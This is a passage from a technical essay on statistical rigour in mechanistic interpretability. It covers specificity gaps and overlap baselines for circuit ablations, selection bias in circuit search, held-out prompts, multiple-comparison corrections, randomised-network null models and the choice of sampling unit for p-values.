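necessity = (accuracy without R − accuracy without C) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 80% intact, 60% without R and 20% without C, necessity is 0.5.

For the comparison with other tasks, write Δ_A(C_B) for the accuracy that task A loses when the researcher ablates task B's circuit. With n tasks, the specificity gap is:

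gap(A) = Δ_A(C_A) − [sum of Δ_A(C_B) over all other tasks B] / (n − 1)

Suppose addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is ablated, and 50, 55, 58, 62 and 65 points when the other five circuits are ablated one at a time. Those five losses average 58 points, so the gap is 2 points. All the losses are measured on the same task, so a fragile task doesn't get a large gap just because any ablation harms it.

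These are averages over models and tasks, except for recurrence, which is a median. Recurrence is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Components | Method | Recurrence | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
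| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks generally did more damage than ablating random sets, but hardly more than ablating other tasks' circuits. True-or-false logic was the main exception to the difference from random sets. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation gave similar results. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps within about a point of zero.

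The addition circuit that EAP-IG finds in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit, so no random control can match it in both number and type of components. Judging by the sizes and proportions that Li and Subramani report, all 30 EAP-IG circuits (six tasks in five models) contain more than half of their model's MLP blocks, so none can be matched exactly. Some of the necessity of 0.56 may therefore reflect that MLP blocks generally matter more than heads.

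### What the circuits share

The small gaps are less surprising given how much the circuits overlap. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for true-or-false logic and the two-names task were identical, so ablating either one was the same experiment.

An overlap needs a baseline too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses the number of components that two random sets would share, which is the product of their sizes divided by the number of components in the pool. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has 24 components and the other tasks' circuits have about 23, out of 234 in the model. By chance they would share:

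24 × 23 / 234 ≈ 2.4

They actually share about 20, which looks like strong evidence of a common mechanism. But about 21 of the 23 components are MLP blocks, as are all 24 in the addition circuit. Two random sets of 24 and 21 MLP blocks, out of 26, would share:

24 × 21 / 26 ≈ 19.4

So nearly all of the overlap comes from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks, regardless of what the tasks have in common. Hanna and colleagues found the same tendency when they used EAP-IG on ten main tasks in five models, one of which was also Gemma 2 2B. Every task's circuit included every MLP block, and they called these shared blocks an "MLP backbone".

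Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two unshared parts, one for each task, and ablated each part separately. For this they used stricter circuits, containing only components selected on all 1,000 prompts. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating an unshared part usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. Addition was again the exception, as ablating its unshared part removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

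This is better evidence against specificity than the original gap, because the shared components stay in place. However, "belonging to one task" here means only that a component is missing from one partner's circuit, so it may still be in the other four. A cleaner version would ablate only the components that appear in no other task's circuit.

### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

A study from August 2026 found much more separation between tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Their six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated importance, replaced the activations of those neurons with values from an altered prompt, and measured accuracy on every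 other task. These are the average losses, in percentage points:

| Domain whose neurons they ablated | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs because it has so many tasks, and some of those tasks are near-duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Weighting the four domains equally would reduce the within-domain loss to 19.1 points, still far above the cross-domain loss. The difference for social reasoning was not significant (p = 0.074).

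Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways. After they adjusted for each measure, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks from different domains.

The study doesn't give a specificity gap for any single task, because the researchers never tested a task's neurons on that task. They considered damage there trivial. Their evidence that language neurons serve language is compatible with every language task using the same neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) has some evidence about single tasks. It found neurons for six instruction-following tasks, and restoring the neurons found for one task usually helped that task the most.

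### Granularity or quantity

Both main studies found that ablating a set of neurons mostly harms performance on the task the set came from or on closely related tasks. It is unclear why circuits of heads and MLP blocks were so unspecific.

One explanation is that an MLP block is too coarse a unit to separate the tasks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks may use different ones, so ablating the whole block would harm all of those tasks.

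But ablating the coarser circuits also removes far more of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG circuit contains 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, which is more than 80% of the model's MLP neurons. The average neuron circuit contains about 2,200 neurons, or less than 1%. A model that has lost 80% of its MLP neurons may well fail at every task. If ablating each circuit reduces every task to its minimum score, all the specificity gaps are zero, however different the mechanisms are.

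The size of the set clearly matters when granularity stays the same. When Han and colleagues ablated 0.05% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain loss was 12.9 times the cross-domain loss. When they ablated 5%, it was 2.6 times. The difference between the two losses grew from 14 to 26 points, though, so it is best to report both losses. In Li and Subramani's study, keeping the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10% cut the EAP-IG gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they kept only the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

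Granularity probably also matters. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of heads and MLP blocks with circuits of single output coordinates that made up a broadly similar share of the model. For related tasks, the coarser circuits were clearly similar, but the finer ones overlapped little. This comparison measured overlap rather than damage from ablation. A direct test would ablate the same number of MLP neurons, once as whole blocks and once as scattered neurons, and compare the specificity gaps.

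Ablating smaller components isn't always enough to separate tasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations, in which ablating one part harms task A and spares task B, while ablating another part does the reverse. In one type of small recurrent network, ablating sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of zero for two unrelated tasks. Ablating learned directions that span many neurons instead gave a score of 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how freely the researchers could choose the directions. A small specificity gap for neurons may therefore mean only that the tasks use different combinations of the same neurons.

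### Why a real circuit can have a small gap

One could also reasonably object to the whole comparison because circuits for different tasks need not be distinct. A model that has learned to find a relevant word in the prompt and copy it can use that ability in many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the two-names task and for a question about the colours of objects shared about 78% of their attention heads. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several items mentioned earlier.

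Li and Subramani discuss this possibility and give an example from Llama 3.2 3B. One of the three heads that appear in all six task circuits puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the true-or-false values in logic problems and 47% on the names in the two-names task. It may be doing a similar job each time. But circuits that share a head may not share a computation. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that the facts a head responds to and its effect on later components may both change with the task.

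Suppose task A needs general machinery G and a special part A′, while task B needs G and a special part B′. Task A then fares as follows:

| Experiment | With A's circuit (G and A′) | With B's circuit (G and B′) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit | A fails | A fails, because G is missing |
| Keep only the circuit | A works | A fails, because A′ is missing |

The specificity gap is zero even though A′ exists and does what the researcher claims. The sufficiency experiment in the last row detects the difference.

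The results of Hanna and colleagues fit this pattern. They chose each circuit to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task. The circuits typically preserved only 11–14% on other tasks of the same broad kind, and 1–5% on tasks of the other kind. Hanna and colleagues built their circuits from edges, so their results don't prove that Li and Subramani's circuits would also pass. But the results do show that circuits can share MLP blocks and still be poor substitutes for each other.

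A small gap therefore counts against the claim that a circuit serves one task and little else, but not against the claim that it carries out the task. Researchers who want to use a circuit to change one behaviour without affecting others need the stronger claim to be true.

### Choosing the comparison tasks

The best comparison tasks differ from the target in one respect at a time. For a claim that a circuit performs addition, a tester might use these:

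| Comparison task | What it shares with addition in digits | Expected damage if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in words | The calculation | Large |
| Copying a number after an equals sign | The digits and the answer format | Small |
| Subject-verb agreement | Only what most tasks need | Small |

If ablating the circuit also ruined number copying, the circuit might only read or write numbers. A comparison with subject-verb agreement alone would not reveal this. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar limit on its own results. Both of its tasks had yes-or-no answers, so it could not separate shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks are multiple-choice, which may reduce the gaps for those three.

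Comparing tasks that are closely and distantly related to the target also gives more information than a single average. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied a common error in which Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". For each of 19 relations, such as country and capital, they found 80 heads whose ablation reduced the error. They scored each set by how much of the right answer's lost lead was restored by ablating it (1 means all of it), then subtracted the average score of all 19 sets on the same relation. A relation's own heads scored 0.51 above that average, heads from related relations 0.07 above, and heads from unrelated relations 0.05 below. Yet ablating 80 heads found on a mixture of relations worked about as well as ablating a relation's own heads, restoring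 1.46 times the lost lead compared with 1.40. The heads are therefore partly specific to their relation, but much of their effect doesn't depend on it.

As with random controls, the model's scores should have room to fall, and the circuits should be about the same size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for the colours question has about 6,900 neurons, more than five times the average for the other tasks, so its larger effect on its own task may be partly due to size. The circuit for the hard science questions has only 173 neurons, but ablating them removed more than half of the model's accuracy on those questions, while ablating the other circuits, which are about 15 times as large on average, removed less than a third. Size can't explain that difference, but when it might explain one, the tester can cut every circuit to the same number of top-ranked components before comparing them.

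## Allowing for the search that found the circuit

Most candidate circuits are selected by a search. An algorithm scores every component and keeps the best ones, or a researcher tries several ways of picking heads and reports the one with the largest effect. Control sets aren't selected this way, even when they match the candidate on size, layer or activation. A candidate can therefore show a larger ablation effect than the controls without having any role in the task.

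### Two ways to win by luck

Suppose a researcher ablates the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on a handful of prompts, and none of the heads matters for the task. The 144 scores are then pure noise. Let them follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the researcher take the five highest as the candidate set. On average, the highest of 144 such scores is about 2.6, the fifth highest is about 1.9, and the top five have a mean of 2.16. The mean score of five heads picked at random has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the candidate's lead over the average random set is:

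2.16 / 0.45 ≈ 4.8 standard deviations

No random set can beat the candidate on these prompts, because the researcher picked the five heads with the highest scores. The p-value will be about as small as the number of control sets allows, so drawing more of them makes it smaller. On fresh prompts, the same five heads' scores would average about zero.

Actual scores combine noise with real differences between heads. If each accounts for half of the variance, the lead falls from 4.8 standard deviations to about 2.4 on fresh prompts. The first set of scores alone doesn't show how much of the lead will remain.

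Testing many sets is another way to get lucky. Suppose a researcher tests 20 candidate sets at the 5% level, and none of them is any better than a random set. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Sets that share heads tend to pass or fail together, which usually makes the chance that at least one passes lower than 64%. But a reader who sees only the set that passed can't know that 19 others were tested.

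### Whether matched random sets are enough

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* picks heads using several "screens", rules based on where a head directs its attention. It acknowledges that trying screens until one shows a large effect could look like a fishing expedition, but argues that layer-matched random sets address this concern directly.

Comparing a screen's heads with other heads in the same layers allows for only part of the search. If ablating the screen's heads does more damage, the choice of layers can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't account for how many screens the researcher tried. The study tried four screens on the two-names task and three on each of three other tasks, all in three models, for a total of 39 combinations. If every screen were worthless and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about two of the 39 would pass.

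The study also reserves the label "primary cause" for the screen with the largest effect, so it compares the best of three or four screens with individual controls rather than with the best of several controls. Some of its effects are large enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction. For example, ablating OLMoE's name-copying heads causes an 18-point loss, while ablating matched sets causes an average loss of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Ranking the effect against the control sets can't show this, because with ten sets the p-value is at least 1/11, and multiplying by four to allow for four screens gives 0.36.

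In the study's favour, its screens select heads by their attention rather than by the damage from ablating them, so noise in the damage scores can't have affected the selection. The study also reports the screens that failed, and one of these failures illustrates the problem. The task was to complete texts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia, ablating the five heads that the screen selected raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, whereas ablating a circuit for the task should lower it. Four of the five heads mainly attended to the first token of the prompt, so the study excluded heads of that kind and screened again. Ablating the new five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, and the study says the second screen recovered the real circuit.

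That may be right, but it was a second attempt, made after the first gave the wrong sign. A layer-matched control for the new heads would not account for the first attempt. With the same exclusion in OLMo and OLMoE, ablating the resulting heads lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in OLMo and raised it by 3 in OLMoE.

### Testing on held-out prompts

Testers can account for selection in four ways, listed here in rough order of strength. They can test on held-out prompts, correct for the number of candidates, search for the control sets as hard as they searched for the candidate, or rerun the whole method on randomised networks.

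Testing on held-out prompts, which played no part in the search, removes the lead that comes from noise. In the example of the 144 heads, the whole lead came from noise. The tester should use these prompts only once. If a researcher checks ten versions of a circuit on them and keeps the best, the prompts have become part of the search.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) follows this rule. It further trains models so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. For each combination of task and model, it used 2,000 prompts for training, 2,000 for choosing a circuit and 1,000 sealed prompts for a single test after the choice. It chose the smallest circuit that stayed within five points of the full model's accuracy. Judged against the original model's accuracy, all 96 chosen circuits met this standard on the prompts used to choose them, and 91 met it on the sealed prompts. A few failures are to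 be expected, because the smallest circuit that meets the standard often meets it narrowly. With fewer prompts for choosing, more circuits would probably have failed.

The held-out score also has to measure what the claim is about. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods 30 times per task, each time with 100 discovery prompts, and evaluated the resulting circuits on separate prompts. Researchers often choose between circuits by faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. In some of the study's pairs of circuits with the same size and discovery method, the more faithful circuit did worse at the task on held-out prompts. In one setting, with zero as the replacement value, it did 11.75 percentage points worse on average. This average covers only pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse, so it doesn't measure how much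 choosing by faithfulness lowers task performance overall.

### What held-out prompts do not fix

If the scores for the 144 heads in the earlier example contained no noise, the differences between heads would be real, and the top five would lead by 4.8 standard deviations on the first prompts and on every later set. But every network whose heads differ in importance has a top five. Some heads may matter more because they affect every prediction, or because they handle punctuation that all the prompts share. Held-out prompts can therefore show that the selected heads matter more than others without showing that the network has a mechanism for the task. For example, Huang's five word-copying heads beat all 1,000 random groups on held-out examples but did not clearly pass the specificity test.

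Fresh prompts also can't be used to distinguish circuits that work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no new cases on which to test the 85. A search that stopped at the first perfect circuit would have found only one of them, and a comparison with random sets would probably have supported it.

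The logic-gate networks in that study are tiny, but the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The chance that any worthless candidate passes is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The stricter threshold requires more control sets, at least 399 for a rank-based p-value of 0.0025.

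The count has to include everything the researcher could have reported as the result, such as failed screens, circuits of other sizes, and runs with a different replacement value or performance measure. For example, Mahale's combinations of settings produced 7,561 circuits for one task.

The candidates are easier to count if the researcher tests all of them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) took the 14 heads of GPT-2 small with the most influence on the two-names task and scored all 16,384 of their subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Each subset's score was how often transplanting its activations from one prompt to the other also carried over the answer. A reader can see exactly how the best subset compares with the rest. But the 14 heads were themselves selected, and they contain only 2,002 of the 481 million possible sets of five heads in the whole model.

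Bonferroni's correction is impractical for 16,384 candidates, because the threshold would be about 0.000003 and reaching it would take at least 327,679 control sets. It would also be much too strict, because subsets of the same 14 heads overlap so heavily that their results are far from independent. For an algorithm that removes edges one at a time from a graph of 32,000 edges, there are too many possible circuits for the correction to be useful.

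### Searching for the controls too

Instead of making the threshold stricter, the tester can give the controls the same number of chances. For 20 candidate sets of heads, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the labels of the heads within each layer.
2. Apply the same shuffle to all 20 candidates. This gives 20 control sets with the same sizes, layers and overlaps as the originals.
3. Ablate all 20 control sets and keep only the largest loss.
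4. Repeat many times, and compare the best candidate's loss with these winning losses.

If the 20 sets behave independently, a candidate that does more damage than 95% of the winners is in about the top 0.26% of single random sets, which is close to the Bonferroni threshold. If the sets overlap, the test is less strict, as it should be. Each draw takes 20 ablations instead of one.

Unsearched controls are often easy to beat, as they were in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In four models, the discovered circuits restored 86 to 94 percentage points more of the full model's performance than random edges did. But the comparison used the circuit size at which the discovered circuit first reached 85%. Any baseline that restores nothing would trail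 by about 85 points at that size, so the result shows little more than that random edges restore nothing.

The same study has better evidence that its circuits did not result from a chance choice of prompts. It repeated the search on three samples of prompts and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, using intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The values were between 0.8 and 1.0. This overlap rules out luck with particular prompts but not a consistent bias in the algorithm, such as EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks whatever the task.

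If nobody can count the candidates a search algorithm considers, the tester can rerun it with the original circuit's edges excluded from the search and see how good an alternative it finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formalizes this idea by calling a model's circuits for a task non-unique if two different circuits both preserve the model's accuracy to within a chosen tolerance, and strongly non-unique if they also overlap little. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have an intersection over union (IoU) of 20/180, or 0.11.

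A rival that does as well as the candidate contradicts the claim that the candidate is the only circuit for the task. It doesn't show that the candidate is worthless, since the network may do the same thing in two places. Failing to find a good rival is only weak evidence for the candidate, because the tester removed the strongest edges from the pool before starting the search.

### Rerunning the method where there is nothing to find

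Even a searched control comes from the trained network, so it can't show how good a circuit the method would find in a network that has no mechanism for the task. To find out, the tester has to run the method on such a network.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the thousands of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, as many of them also return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It proposes this test:

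1. Run the method on the trained network and record how well its explanation scores. For a circuit, the score could be faithfulness.
2. Make B randomised versions of the network.
3. Run the whole method again on each one, and score each explanation on the network it came from.
4. Compute the p-value by ranking the original score among the B others, with the same formula as for control sets.

Step 3 includes the search, so any advantage that searching gives in the trained network is also available in the randomised ones. This makes the test stronger than a comparison with even a large number of random sets.

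The paper lists several kinds of null model, which preserve different things:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn at random | The architecture | Everything the network learned |
| Weights redrawn in some blocks | What the other parts learned, such as the token embeddings | What those blocks learned |
| Activations rotated at random | The lengths of the vectors and the angles between them | Any special role for single coordinates |
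| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by that point | What it learned later |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The link between inputs and right answers |

The choice of null depends on the claim, as the choice of control set does. Rotating the activations is a sensible null for the claim that particular neurons represent a concept. It is useless for the claim that the concept can be read from the activations with a simple linear formula, because the formula can be rotated in the same way and will work just as well.

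### Three experiments with probes

The paper applies the test to three tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. All three use probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations.

In the sentiment experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 texts, separately for every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and tested the probes on texts held out from training. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on the same layer of a randomised BERT, although the lead over the randomised networks grew in later layers.

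A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average vector contains some information about which words a review uses. A probe can therefore learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews even though the network is untrained. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but this result shows that beating a guess is poor evidence that it has, even on held-out texts.

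The part-of-speech experiment classified each word in 500 sentences as a noun, a verb and so on. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the usual baseline of always choosing the most common category. The paper points out that the word itself often reveals its part of speech and that this information survives a pass through random layers, so the relevant quantity is how much the trained layers add.

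In the last experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. This time the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after a pass through all the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That figure is large mainly because results varied little between the randomised networks, so it is compatible with a modest improvement. The trained layers seem to add geographical information, but much of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings.

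### Circuit discovery on scrambled networks

Probes measure whether information is present in a network, not whether the network uses it, so these experiments don't show how often circuit discovery would fail the same test. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced ACDC. They ran three discovery methods on a two-layer model with 16 attention heads and 305 edges, and on a "reset" version made by shuffling the weights within each layer. The shuffling destroyed the model's ability to continue repeated text but kept properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer.

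The three methods were ACDC; subnetwork probing, which learns by gradual adjustment which components to keep; and HISP, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of importance. The researchers measured how closely each circuit could reproduce the output of the original trained model. All three methods did much better on the trained network than on the reset one, so they were detecting something real. But subnetwork probing and HISP also improved their match on the reset network when the replacement value was zero, and subnetwork probing did so somewhat with values from altered inputs too. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

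They compared the methods by plotting the results and did not calculate a p-value from many reset networks. Shi and colleagues calculated p-values, but they took all their random circuits from the trained network.

Méloux and colleagues also found circuits in untrained networks, but these were random networks that happened to compute a logic gate. They found several explanations for how the networks did this, and these were not false positives because the networks really did compute the gate. A tester should therefore check that the randomised networks can't do the task before using their circuits as examples of what the method finds when there is no circuit to find.

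### How low the bar is

One objection is that a network with random weights is too weak a baseline. It can't add, copy names or write grammatical sentences, so a circuit for any of these tasks will usually score better in the trained network. This difference shows that the circuit's score depends on training, but not that the circuit is the right one or that it is specific to the task. The Dead Salmons paper agrees and calls correcting the errors this comparison catches "a low bar". Its larger concern is that many incompatible explanations can fit the same network, as with the 85 XOR circuits.

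A harder null would lack the mechanism but keep as much of the rest of the model as possible. A checkpoint from just before the model learned the task comes close, but only if the model learned it late. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that in its three models, the heads that continue repeated sequences formed within the first 0.3–2% of training, so a checkpoint from before then has learned little else. Another option is randomly redrawing the weights of only the layers that contain the circuit, though this also damages whatever else those layers do.

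The scoring method can also make the null too hard or too easy to beat. Many circuit studies report the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit preserves. If that difference is only 0.01 in a randomised network, a circuit with a difference of 0.02 preserves 200% of it and appears to beat any real circuit. Conmy and colleagues avoided this by comparing the reset network's circuits with the trained model's output, but this makes the null easier to beat, since the reset network would not be expected to produce that output. A tester could instead use the raw logit difference in both networks, which directly measures how well each circuit does the task.

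Rerunning a search can also take a lot of compute. One small ACDC run on GPT-2 small took Conmy and colleagues eight minutes on a single graphics processor, so running it on 100 randomised networks would take about 13 hours. Their larger runs sometimes took several hours each, and 100 of those would take weeks on the same processor. Gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG need much less compute, so the test is practical for them even in larger models.

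## Computing significance without inflating it

A p-value depends on what the calculation treats as an independent draw, or sampling unit. In an ablation study, the sampling unit can be a prompt, a set of components or a trained model. For example, comparing a candidate with one random set can give a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰ if prompts are the sampling units, but the p-value can't go below 0.5 if sets are the units.

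### What a repeat of the experiment would change

If a null hypothesis is true, at most 5% of repeats of the experiment will give a p-value below 0.05. Goeman and Bühlmann pointed out that the meaning of a p-value therefore depends on what counts as a repeat. Repeating a subject-sampling test means measuring the same genes in new patients, while repeating a gene-sampling test means drawing new genes and measuring them in the same patients. A small p-value from a gene-sampling test suggests that other genes of the same kind would behave similarly in these patients, but it is not evidence about other patients.

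The developers of iGA, a gene-sampling method, claimed that it could give "statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication", even with one pair of subjects. Goeman and Bühlmann replied that such a p-value applies only to that pair. If it applied to people in general, a biologist could treat a single gene as a gene set and show that it differs between patients and healthy people by measuring one patient and one healthy person.

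Ablations have three possible units:

| Sampling unit | What a repeat would change | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The prompts | These particular sets would differ on other prompts of the same kind |
| Component set | The control sets | The candidate does unusually large damage for a set from this pool |
| Trained model | The model, with a new search for the circuit | The result would hold in other models of the same kind |

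Most ablation studies have far more prompts than control sets or models, so tests over prompts give the smallest p-values. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language. They called these neurons "stable" if they remained specific to the language after the words in each sentence were shuffled, and "order-sensitive" if they did not. They zeroed each group while the model read 100 sentences, did the same with an equal number of random neurons, and compared the results with a paired t-test. This test takes the difference between the two results for each sentence and divides the average difference by its standard error.

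These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. The ratios are perplexity after ablation divided by perplexity before, so a ratio above 1 means damage:

| Neurons zeroed | Ratio, selected neurons | Ratio, random neurons | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, order-sensitive | 0.799 | 0.312 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| Chinese, stable | 0.842 | 0.150 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵² |
| Chinese, order-sensitive | 0.082 | 3.152 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷⁶ |

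Given the p-values, the same neurons would almost certainly give similar results on other sentences from the same source. But in the two Chinese rows, zeroing one set of random neurons cut perplexity to 15% of its normal value, while zeroing the other more than tripled it. The two sets were matched to different groups and may differ in size, so they aren't interchangeable. Still, random neurons in this model clearly have very different effects. If the controls for the stable neurons had tripled perplexity, the same t-test would have shown that the stable neurons matter significantly less than random ones.

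The results for Llama-3.2-1B are better evidence, although their p-values are mostly larger. All eight control ratios were between 0.947 and 1.055, while zeroing the stable Hindi neurons gave a ratio of 2.79. That comparison is convincing because the ratio barely changes with the choice of random neurons, and a test over sentences doesn't measure that variation.

Suppose random sets differ in their true damage with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that two random sets typically differ by about 7 points. Suppose the difference between two sets also varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a standard error of 1 point over 100 prompts. A paired t-test will then find a significant difference between two random sets about 78% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it will do so about 98% of the time. These results are correct because the sets do differ in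 true damage, even though neither set is special.

Testers should average each set's effect over the prompts, then compare the candidate with many control sets. More prompts make each average more precise, but they don't increase the number of control sets.

### Prompts and models that are not independent

Even for a claim about prompts, the number of prompts can overstate the sample size. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied which neurons of the coding model OpenCoder-1.5B respond to each Python construct, such as a "for" loop. For each construct, Wilam generated 720 prompts by making 90 variations of each of eight basic code patterns, changing the names and the surrounding code. Wilam then generated a second batch the same way to see how much the results changed.

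The two batches shared the same eight patterns and differed only in names and surroundings, so they agreed too closely, and error bars based on the difference between them were too narrow. Wilam therefore computed the uncertainty by resampling whole patterns. Anyone who tests a circuit on thousands of prompts made from a few sentence templates has the same problem and can solve it by resampling whole templates.

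For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested. If ablating a circuit does more damage than the average control ablation in all five models tested, a sign test gives p = (1/2)⁵, or 0.031. With four models, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625. These figures assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful when they share an architecture or training data. Checkpoints from one training run do not count as separate models.

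### Whether a rank in one network is an inference

One could object that ranking a candidate among control sets involves no inference, because GPT-2 small is a single fixed model. A tester who ablated all 481 million of its sets of five heads would know the candidate's exact rank.

In one respect this favours the method. Gene-sampling tests misled biologists because they wanted to know about new patients, but a circuit researcher's claim is often about one network, in which case a second is unnecessary. The objection is right, though, that the p-value has a limited meaning. It is the probability that a set picked without regard to what its components do would rank at least as high as the candidate. Nobody picked the candidate that way, so the p-value is only a benchmark and doesn't predict that the result will replicate.

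The candidate's rank is still uncertain because the tester has ablated only a sample of the control sets and used only a sample of prompts. To check how much the rank varies with the choice of prompts, the tester can save each set's effect on every prompt, then repeatedly resample the prompts and recompute the rank. This requires no new ablations.

Such a test therefore shows only that ablating the candidate did more damage than ablating, say, 99% of control sets on this kind of prompt in this network. Shi and colleagues note that their tests assume a fixed experimental set-up and that conclusions can differ significantly between set-ups.

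### When the members of a set move together

The sampling unit also determines the sample size. In a study of 10,000 genes in 20 patients, the sample size is 20 if the patients are the units and 10,000 if the genes are. The larger number is valid only if the genes are independent, and genes with a shared function usually aren't.

Goeman and Bühlmann ran a simulation to measure the effect. Each dataset had 10,000 genes and 20 subjects in two groups of ten, and the genes were divided into 100 sets of 100. Genes in the same set had a correlation of ρ, and genes in different sets were uncorrelated. No gene differed between the groups, so every significant set was a false positive. The researchers listed the genes that passed a t-test at 0.05, then used a standard enrichment test, which treats genes as independent, to find sets with unusually many listed genes. They generated 5,000 datasets for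 each value of ρ. These are the shares of sets that passed at three thresholds:

| Correlation within sets | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.0013 | 0.000012 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 | 0.00058 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A correlation of 0.5 produces 49 times as many false positives as the threshold allows at 0.001, and 18,000 times as many at one in a million. The inflation is worst at strict thresholds, which researchers use when they test many sets.

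The last row, where ρ is 1, shows why this happens. All 100 genes in a set are copies of one another, so either all of them pass the t-test, with probability 0.05, or none does. If they all pass, the enrichment test treats this one chance event as 100 independent successes and returns a p-value of almost zero.

For an average of m results with equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, the correct variance is larger than the variance under independence by this factor:

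1 + (m − 1)ρ

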